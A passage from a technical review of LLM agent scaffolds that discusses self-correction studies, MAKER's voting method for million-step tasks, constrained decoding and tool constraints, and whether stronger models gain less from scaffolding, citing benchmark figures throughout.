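The error counts also suggest that the scaffold would gain more from catching more errors than from repairing more of those it already catches. Repairing every flagged workbook would gain two more tasks. Flagging all 40 wrong workbooks, with the same fix rate, would gain 24, or six points. The low catch rate is understandable, because recalculating a spreadsheet shows what the formulas produce but not what the user wanted, and a model still had to judge whether the two matched. In *EviACT*, where enforcing the checks added eight points, the scaffold could instead run a program's tests.

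False alarms could have made the result worse. Dastidar's formula for the net gain per step is (1 − p)cr − pfb, where r here is the fix rate and b is the probability that a false alarm leads the model to damage correct work. A stronger model makes fewer errors to fix and produces more correct work that false alarms can damage, so a check that helps a weak model can make a strong one less reliable.

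Dastidar also had Opus check its own workbooks in place of the small model, and successful repairs fell from six to two. This was a single run. It did not include another large model as the checker, so the small model's advantage could come from its independence or its special training.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Many scaffolds ask a model to review its own answer because this takes little extra work and needs no external check. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on GPT-4 with 200 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the review as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. GPT-4 could correct some of its errors, but it could not reliably identify which answers were wrong,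 and it changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

The same paper also reports a test of debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem for each method, an early GPT-3.5 model scored 83.0% on the full set of problems using debate and 88.2% using a simple majority vote over independent answers.

Newer models are better at correcting themselves, at least on some tasks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved accuracy on complex reasoning but offered little to models that already reason at length before answering. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains on SAT, a logic problem that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A solution may be hard to find, but it can be checked by going through the list. Self-correction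 raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, without changing any correct answers to wrong ones, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

On the multiple-choice part of a harder reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, a net loss of half a percentage point. DeepSeek V3.1 gained almost four points on the same questions. Self-correction without outside feedback therefore no longer consistently makes answers worse, as it did in 2023, but its value depends on how easily the model can check the answer. When checking is as mechanical as in SAT, a few lines of ordinary code could do it without error.

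Agents' tasks are often harder to check than logic puzzles. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success, and some that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the agent started tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

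*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had an agent review data analyses and estimate how often repeating the analysis would give a more positive conclusion. Its estimates were only moderately correlated with the actual frequency (0.34), and the correlation fell to 0.18 when the data contained no real effect, which is when a warning would have been most useful. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point.

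### Revising an attempt or starting again

After a failed check, a scaffold can let the model continue from its existing work or discard it and start over. Continuing lets the model learn from the failure, but the failed attempts take up space in its context. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips. Software scored every submission, so the agents had reliable feedback throughout sessions of up to 100 million tokens.

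They measured progress in Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning ten times as often as losing. The gain from fresh attempts can be calculated exactly. If one group contains n independent attempts and another contains m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds that it belongs to the first group are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gives a lead of 400 points, whatever the task.

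At small budgets, several agents gained more than this by revising their work. Their progress then slowed, and at the largest budgets all four gained less from continuing than they would have from starting over. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to expected win rates of about 82% and 89%. The slowdown came after the scaffolds had compressed the history a few times, so better context handling might delay it.

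Restarting helps only if the scaffold can identify the best attempt, which the automatic scores made easy here. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on search, coding, reasoning and tool use, without such scores to guide the agents. More attempts raised the share of tasks solved at least once, but the agents often failed to pick the correct attempt. Allowing more turns within one attempt raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers they had reached with fewer turns.

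### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for the scaffold view comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi without an external check. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. MAKER made every move correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

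MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of the model, which receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls answer the same question, and MAKER accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

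1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of a flawless run is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a million flawless moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method can in principle handle much longer tasks. In the actual run, the model was right more than 99% of the time, and a lead of three was enough.

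MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, whereas Forge repairs malformed output. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a repairing parser, but with it the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. When the format was broken, the model's reasoning was often wrong too. Repair makes sense when the model merely uses the wrong notation, but here it kept answers that should have been discarded.

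Voting is weaker than checking. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's votes as random redundancy, not as a rule that determines whether an answer is right. Voting picks the most common answer, so it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and if separate calls don't keep making the same mistake. When those conditions fail, majority voting stalls, as it did on MATH.

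The Towers of Hanoi met these conditions unusually well. Every prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to devise one. The only history it needed was the current position and the last move. Each move had one correct answer, so software could count votes by exact match, and the moves were so alike that the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample beforehand. Errors were also close to independent: in two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

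Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and claim success only for execution. They leave open how many important tasks people can break into steps this small. Independent votes are also harder to obtain when the steps depend on one another's judgements. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes a tax calculation in which misclassifying the product can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. If every voter on the tax rate starts from the same wrong classification, they can all agree on the wrong rate.

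## What constrained tools add, and whose knowledge they contain

MAKER's prompts contained a correct strategy for the puzzle, so the people who wrote them deserve part of the credit for its flawless run. Whenever a scaffold restricts what a model can do, it is similarly unclear how much credit the model deserves. The restriction may prevent slips in work the model already knows how to do. It may also supply knowledge the model lacks, such as which step comes next. Both raise the score, but supplied knowledge helps only on tasks the developer anticipated.

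### SWE-agent's interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) proposed designing tools around a language model's weaknesses, much as code editors are designed to suit human programmers. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% with an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% with the SWE-agent interface. The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a shell agent that didn't.

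The interface offers a few simple commands, including an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file and shows the result. A linter, a program that detects syntax errors, discards any edit that would break the code, and the scaffold prompts the model to try again. Removing the linter lowered the score by three points, to 15.0%. Removing the edit command instead lowered it to 10.3%. Three points is only nine tasks, so chance may explain part of the linter's effect.

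Some tools made performance worse. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the model scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no search tool, because it looked through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

The linter is a good example of a tool that releases ability the model already has, because it contains the rules of Python but no information about the bug. More than half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit, and a single failure cut the chance of eventually making a successful edit from 90.5% to 57.2%. The linter could not prevent the most common remaining failure, a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which accounted for 52% of unsolved tasks. The mini-SWE-agent results showed that recent models do about as well with only a shell.

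### A refund under six constraints

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle. The agent should look up the order, confirm that it qualifies, and refund $40. The table lists six ways to constrain the agent's tools, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Constraint | What it prevents | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer tool descriptions | Nothing outright, though mistakes become less likely | Everything |
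| Fewer tools | Paying by another route, such as a general account credit | When to refund, which order, and how much |
| Schema validation | Running a refund call that has no order number or gives the amount in words | Whether the order number and amount are right |
| Decoding restricted by a grammar | Writing such a call in the first place | Whether the order number and amount are right |
| Action filter | Refunding someone else's order, refunding twice, or paying more than the price | Whether the customer's reason qualifies |
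| Enforced step order | Refunding before any lookup | What to conclude from the lookup |

A tool's description can strongly influence whether a model selects it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analysed 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Models were up to 260% more likely to select a well-described tool than an equivalent one with a poor description. This figure doesn't measure whether the model completes the task.

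A schema lists the fields that a call must contain and the type of each. If a call fails validation, the scaffold can return an error or repair the call itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a repair only when the call has exactly one possible reading. An amount written as "$40" has one reading, but "1.500" could mean one and a half dollars or fifteen hundred, and a scaffold that chose between them would be making a decision that belonged to the model.

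An action filter needs more information than a schema. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes whether a call is well formed from whether it is permitted. Permission can depend on the database, earlier actions, and whether someone has authorised a refund. Its filter checks each call against policies compiled in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and admits only calls the policies allow.

The sequence of steps can be enforced loosely or completely. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes two systems for repairing software. RepairAgent changes which tools are available at each stage, while Agentless replaces the model's choice of steps with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. Enforcing the sequence is not enough for the refund, because an agent could look up one order and then refund another. Preventing that requires a filter that compares the two order numbers.

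### How a grammar masks tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which software converts into a probability. Just before a token is chosen, constrained decoding works out which tokens the required format allows next and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of JSON, a standard text format for structured data, where the only tokens allowed after an opening brace are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace.

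Each allowed token's probability p is then divided by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model is filling in the refund amount and gives "forty" a probability of 50%, "40" 30% and "400" 20% (these numbers are invented). A schema that requires a number rules out "forty", so Z is 0.5. The chance of the correct "40" rises from 30% to 60%, but the chance of "400" also doubles, from 20% to 40%. The mask removes a formatting error but doesn't make the model any better at choosing between the two amounts. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise states that masking guarantees that a completed output follows the grammar, not that its content is correct.

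Now suppose the scaffold also reads the price from the order and rules out anything above $40. The model can no longer write "400", so it writes "40" every time. This second constraint supplied the answer, since even an untrained model will choose correctly when only one option is left.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) proves the general version. With the prompt and the model's reasoning held fixed, masking divides the probability of the correct answer by the product of the Z values across the decoding steps. Each Z is at most 1, so the probability can't fall as long as the constraint permits the correct answer. The more wrong options the constraint excludes, the larger the gain.

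Their experiments fit this. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. The researchers compared a format constraint, which only ensured the answer could be extracted, with a validity constraint, which also required exactly four letters. The validity constraint gave more consistent gains, up to 17.4%. Constraining the reasoning itself helped less consistently. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics problems but lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6%.

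### AutoHarness and illegal moves

In a chess competition between language models, 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had the same model write software to prevent such moves. They used 145 one- and two-player text games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku, and removed any list of legal moves from the games' messages.

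For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one function that proposes a move and another that judges whether a move is legal. The researchers ran the code in the game until it made an illegal move or crashed, then gave the model up to five of the failed steps and asked for a better version. A search procedure kept several versions and chose which to improve next. The process took 14.5 rounds on average, and chess took 64. In fresh test runs, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

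During play, the model proposes a move and the code checks whether it is legal. If it isn't, the scaffold prompts the model again with a warning. The researchers tested this on 32 games. In the 16 two-player games, Flash with this filter won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In the 16 single-player games, the average rewards were as follows.

| Player | Average reward |
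|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with filter | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Program written by Flash, no model during play | 0.870 |

Two puzzles, Peg Jump and Rush Hour, account for about two thirds of the filter's gain in the single-player games. Unfiltered Flash also made the most illegal moves on these two, 32% and 18% of the total. The filter contains the rules of the game but no strategy, and it helped most where breaking the rules was the main problem, as we would expect if it let the model use ability it already had.

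The comparison with Pro is weaker, because Pro played without a filter and also made illegal moves (17% of its moves in Peg Jump). As with Forge's headline result, a guarded small model beat an unguarded large one, so we don't know how a guarded large model would have done. Even with the filter, between 1.5% and 3.5% of moves in live play were illegal in four of the puzzles.

At the other extreme, in the last row of the table, the researchers asked Flash for a program that chooses every move itself, and gave it the game's rewards and the illegal moves as feedback. The program narrowly outscored GPT-5.2 overall, though GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the program on three. All the knowledge used during play is in the scaffold, and some of it is very specific. For example, the Minesweeper program relies on the board having ten mines, so it would go wrong on a board with more.

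### Whether format restrictions harm reasoning

Constraints can also lower scores. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that format restrictions often hurt reasoning, though they sometimes helped with classification. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in plain text but 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON layout. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so broken syntax does not explain the loss. On another task, the same model in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasoning.

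In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, that the prompts were unequal. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With better prompts, an 8B Llama model scored higher with constraints than without on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. These gains are small, and Kurt's company had an interest in the result, but the objection to the prompts is sound.

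Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two possible causes by giving models the same formatting instructions with and without a mask. In six open-weight models, the instructions alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format recovered most of the loss. The instructions caused no average loss in three recent commercial models, though masking sharply reduced the accuracy of one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, in formats other than JSON.

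The proof that masking can't hurt holds the reasoning fixed, but here the mask also covered any reasoning the model wrote in its answer, so the 1.6-point loss doesn't contradict the proof. The scoring also differed. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, while Lee and colleagues used a fallback method to find correct answers in badly formatted text. The stricter scoring is closer to an agent's situation, because software has to be able to read a tool call before running it.

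For agents, a valid call with the wrong content is a more serious risk than a malformed call, because it runs, while a malformed call produces an error that can trigger a retry. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models of under two billion parameters on simple tasks. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were both valid and correct stayed about the same, going from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

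In Ray's most striking result, one of these models booked meetings on a calendar, and correct bookings fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. Every booking matched the schema even without enforcement, so a mask that blocked only schema violations would have changed almost nothing. Something else probably differed, such as a fixed order of fields or the wording of the prompt. All 104 failures under enforcement included a wrong duration, which suggests one specific fault rather than a general loss of reasoning.

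A mask can even stop an agent from acting. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) observed in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that several open-weight models stopped calling tools when a schema for the final answer was active. The schema ruled out the tokens that begin a tool call, so the models went straight to an answer that fit the schema. In the refund example, the agent would return a correctly formatted confirmation without opening the order. Letting the model finish its tool calls before applying the schema restored normal behaviour.

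### A strict prompt that lowered scores

*It's Not the Capability* (Cho, May 2026), by the same author as *It's Not the Size*, reported that a stricter scaffold can make some models perform worse. The study gave six models 24 small tasks, such as editing a configuration file or returning facts from a file as JSON. The light prompt contained little more than the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step process and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt had six stages, the same kind of list, success criteria and verification instructions.

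| Tasks solved out of 24 | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The drop for Gemini and the jump for Qwen3.5 2B are too large to be explained that way.

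All 18 of Gemini's failures with the two longer prompts were format violations. It still solved every task in the two categories that involved editing or repairing files. Cho suggests that the process instructions led it to add explanations where the task required bare JSON. The longer prompts called for a plan and a response or report, so Gemini may have been following them.

The study is weak evidence against constraints because its strict scaffold consisted of extra instructions, which the model could ignore or misread. A mask on the final output, or a few lines of code to extract the JSON, would probably have fixed many of Gemini's failed runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* advises against relying on a sentence in the prompt to correct a weak model's faults.

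### A test for attribution

One way to tell whether a constraint helps the model use an ability it already has or supplies knowledge from the constraint's designer is to keep the constraint fixed and test the agent on tasks the designer has never seen. If the gain persists, the model probably already had the ability. If someone has to rewrite the constraint for each new task, it contains part of the solution, and that part of the gain comes from whoever wrote it.

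General schema checks pass this test. Zambelli's Forge runs validation, rescue parsing and retries even when the developer has specified no steps. Forge can also run as a proxy between an existing agent and its model, where it applies these checks without any description of the task.

Step enforcement works only if a developer has written a list of required steps for the workflow. The proxy leaves it out because a single request does not contain the workflow. When a benchmark supplies the correct list for each scenario, the score partly measures the benchmark author's knowledge of the solution.

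Many constraints fall between these two cases, and how we judge them depends on how different the new tasks are. The rule that an agent must look up an order before refunding it applies to every refund but doesn't help with a change of address. An AutoHarness filter for chess works in any chess position but is useless for checkers, although the method that produced it worked on all 145 games. The four-letter constraint is narrower than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues had to change it to eight letters when they extended their task from four names to eight.

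A second comparison that helps with these middle cases is to state the constraint in the prompt as advice, without enforcing it. If the agent does as well as it did under enforcement, it was missing the information; if it does worse, it had the information but did not reliably act on it. *EviACT*'s eight-point gain from enforcement came from this kind of comparison. For the refund agent, this means telling it to look up the order first, leaving the refund tool unlocked, and counting how often it issues a refund without doing so.

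## Whether better models need less scaffolding

Some constraints raise scores by getting a model to use ability it already has. A better model should need less of this help because it makes fewer of the mistakes a scaffold corrects. Forge's results fit this expectation, since the scaffold added 46 points to an 8B model's score and 13 to that of the best commercial model. If scaffold effects generally shrink as models improve, studies of small models reveal little about how much scaffolding helps the strongest ones. Two benchmarks from 2026 found that scaffolds helped stronger models less, but a third study, which registered this prediction before collecting its data, rejected it.

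### Ten models in seven scaffolds

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data. A program graded the files each agent left behind. It gave credit for each finished part of a task, but none if the agent tampered with protected files or disclosed sensitive data. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Average score | Range of scores across scaffolds | Range of full-credit rates |
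|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7 | 66.5 to 73.1 | 23.0% to 32.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.3 | 61.8 to 70.3 | 22.3% to 35.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.0 | 60.0 to 69.5 | 25.2% to 32.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.2 | 52.2 to 59.6 | 21.5% to 26.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 25.9 to 65.1 | 17.2% to 33.2% |

The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each model's seven scores. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less, with a rank correlation of −0.76. A value of −1 would mean that every model varied less than all the weaker ones. Leaving out Qwen, whose scores spanned 39 points, weakened the correlation only to −0.67.

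Qwen's results in Goose, its worst scaffold, suggest why a better model's performance might vary less across scaffolds. Goose offers a shell and a tool for viewing images, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen called a nonexistent tool 69 times, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Seven of the ten models have averages within two points of one another, and each model attempted each task only once per scaffold, so their order could easily change on a rerun. The pattern also depends on partial credit. If we count only fully completed tasks, the strongest model's score varied by nine points across scaffolds, while the score of Gemma, the second-weakest model, varied by five.

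A strong model may also make up for a poor scaffold by working longer, which the score does not show. GPT-5.6 Sol made 38 requests per task in its worst scaffold, Nanobot, and 9 to 15 in the others. Each task cost about three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw.

### Long documents with and without a scaffold

*Harness-Bench* compares working scaffolds with one another. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a bare baseline, in which the model reads the whole input and answers directly. Its four tasks each involve a large collection of text or code. In one, the agent must find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict facts established elsewhere, and in another, the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a query. Only an exactly correct answer counts. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

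| Model | No scaffold | Best of four scaffolds | Average of four scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 38.5% | 19.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

With its best scaffold, Qwen gained 38.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained eight. Three of the four scaffolds lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average. But Kimi-K2.6, which started at zero like Qwen, stayed there. A model apparently has to be good enough to use a scaffold to benefit from one, so models of middling ability may gain the most, and not the weakest models.

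GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-point gain also obscures a very large effect on one task. In mini-SWE-agent, its score on the memo task rose from 44% to 100%, while its scores on the other three fell by 2 to 16 points. With a shell, the model could collect the facts into a table and run a script that checked every claim against them. This cost $0.58 per attempt, compared with $1.17 for reading the memos directly. A strong model can still gain a lot from a scaffold that lets it run code, if the task suits that approach.

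### The ceiling effect

The most a scaffold can add to a model's score shrinks as the model's own score approaches 100%. A model that scores 97% without a scaffold can gain at most three percentage points from one. Smaller gains for better models therefore do not show that the scaffold has become less effective.

Log-odds are one way to deal with this. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model from 50% to 80% and a strong one from 90% to 97.3%.

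| | Without scaffold | With scaffold | Gain in points | Odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1 to 4 | 1.39 |
| Strong model | 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 | 9 to 36 | 1.39 |

The strong model gains about a quarter as many percentage points as the weaker one, but the scaffold multiplies both models' odds of success by four. Percentage points are the better measure for counting extra completed tasks, and log-odds for judging whether the scaffold's influence has weakened. The smaller gain can still matter a lot in long tasks. If the strong model has to succeed ten times in a row, the scaffold raises its chance from 35% to 76%.

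The fading in *LongHarness Bench* remains after this conversion. The best scaffold multiplied the odds by about 7 for GLM-5.3, 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No multiple can be calculated for Qwen and Kimi because their odds start at zero. A ceiling cannot explain much of the pattern in *Harness-Bench* either, because no model averaged more than 73.1 in any scaffold.

Forge's figures are much less informative. The small model rose from 53% to 99%, which multiplied its odds of success by 88. The best commercial model rose from 87% to about 100%, which multiplied its odds by 15 if the final score was 99% and by 149 if it was 99.9%. A short test cannot measure the final score precisely enough to show whether Forge helped the commercial model less than the small one.

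### A prediction registered in advance

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the scaffold would matter less for the leading models. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold, ReAct, is the simple loop that METR also used. In the second, planner-actor-rater, one copy of the model plans, another acts, and a third accepts the answer or sends it back. In the third, planner-executor, the model writes a full plan and then carries it out in a fresh prompt. The table shows scores on the 86 harder questions (Level 2), excluding runs that a software fault ended.

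| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap (points) | Gap between the two planning scaffolds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

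Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, had the largest gap. In a statistical test on the log-odds, which a ceiling does not distort in the same way, scaffold effects differed between models but did not shrink with capability. Starace therefore rejected the prediction. On the easier Level 1 questions, the gaps did shrink, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. One of Starace's two explanations is that the better models' scores had less room to vary there.

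The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate. During the study, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that the client software could not read. The fault ended 314 attempts, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, and accounts for most of the missing data in 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level. For Opus at Level 2, it removed 17% of the attempts in one planning scaffold and 21% in the other. Counting those attempts as failures instead of dropping them cuts the gap from 28 points to 14. The fault arose after software had trimmed web addresses from a long history, so the lost attempts were probably harder than average. Dropping them makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, but some would probably have succeeded, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

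ReAct also had different tools. It gave the model a web browser to operate step by step, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. So the gap between ReAct and the others combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. That gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as originally predicted, though Gemini's 11-point gap fits the prediction less well.

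The study also ran the models with reasoning mode off, contrary to its registered plan, because the cost of using it was hard to predict. The planning scaffolds might have added less with reasoning on, particularly for the models trained most heavily to reason, because making a model plan before acting may supply some of what reasoning mode provides.

Across all five models, not just the Claude models, the two with the highest average Level 2 scores, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, have the two smallest gaps. This is only weak evidence that better models need less scaffolding, because the sample is so small. Still, the study shows that a capable model can lose many points in an unsuitable set-up, whether the cause is the loop or the tools.

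### How training absorbs a scaffold

If scaffold effects do fade, training is one likely reason. A developer can run a model in a scaffold, keep the transcripts of successful runs and train the model on them. The model learns to write a plan, notice an error or try another approach without software telling it to. A model that sets its own time limit on shell commands, as GPT-6 Astra often did in PI, no longer needs the scaffold to set one. Recent models also manage without SWE-agent's special editing commands.

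*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests how far a model can learn to do without a scaffold. The teacher is a model in a scaffold, and the student is a model trained on the teacher's transcripts that has to match the teacher without the scaffold.

In the largest test, the teacher was Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that arranges calls to the model in a tree. The calls at the bottom each attempt the same competition mathematics problem, and each call above them writes a new solution based on several earlier ones. With 85 calls per problem, the teacher solved 43.6%, while the untrained model solved about 31% in a single attempt. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's transcripts, reached about 36%, roughly 40% of the scaffold's gain. Increasing the number of trainable parameters added only 2.2 points, and training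 every weight made little difference. A student with four billion parameters surpassed the teacher, but larger models are usually better at mathematics to begin with, so part of its success may not come from the transcripts.

Smaller experiments, in which the researchers trained tiny models from scratch, separate the possible causes more cleanly. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. Gai and colleagues varied the number of transcripts, the length of training and the mixture of puzzles, and a student of the teacher's size always fell short. Three changes narrowed or closed the gap:

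- In Sokoban and a bracket-matching task, larger students came closer to the teacher.
- In the bracket task, a same-size student matched a teacher with a simpler scaffold, which only deleted a few symbols after an error and tried again. It matched on familiar types of problem but not fully on unfamiliar ones.
- In an arithmetic task that took 20 steps, a student that wrote out 19 or 20 of them matched the scaffold, while students that wrote out far fewer did much worse.

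The same paper also tested the tree scaffold on QED-Nano, a small model that its developers had trained intensively to write mathematical proofs. Trees of up to seven calls produced no detectable gain. A tree of 40 calls helped, but its transcript would have been over five times longer than the context available for training. Better training may therefore eliminate the benefit of small scaffolds first, while large ones continue to help.

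### Why a short answer cannot replace a search

Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds do more than a student of a certain kind can learn, however much data it sees. Their example is a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The task is to determine whether any path leads from a starting point to a target. The argument has five steps:

1. The scaffold asks the model only whether an arrow joins one given point to another. The model can answer by looking up a single entry in a table.
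2. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and repeatedly asks where the arrows from them lead. For N points, it needs at most N² questions to settle whether a path exists.
3. The student has to answer from the whole graph at once. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit whose depth stays the same as the input grows can imitate it. Problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.
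4. Letting the student write a short chain of reasoning does not help if the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. There are then few enough possible chains for a circuit to check them all in parallel, with just two extra layers.
5. Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. If the student could solve every path-finding problem, then every problem in NL would also belong to TC⁰.

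The result depends on the widely believed conjecture that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, no student of this kind can replace the scaffold on every graph.

The theorem concerns performance on all inputs as graphs grow without limit, so a model could still handle the graphs that come up in practice. It also covers only short chains of reasoning, so a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering could carry out the search in its own text, much as the arithmetic student did when it wrote out enough steps. Training would then have moved the search from the scaffold into the model's output, but the search would still have to be done. Other functions, such as running a unit test, still take place outside the model.

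### Consistency across model generations

Retries and external checks would become less necessary if consistency improved along with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

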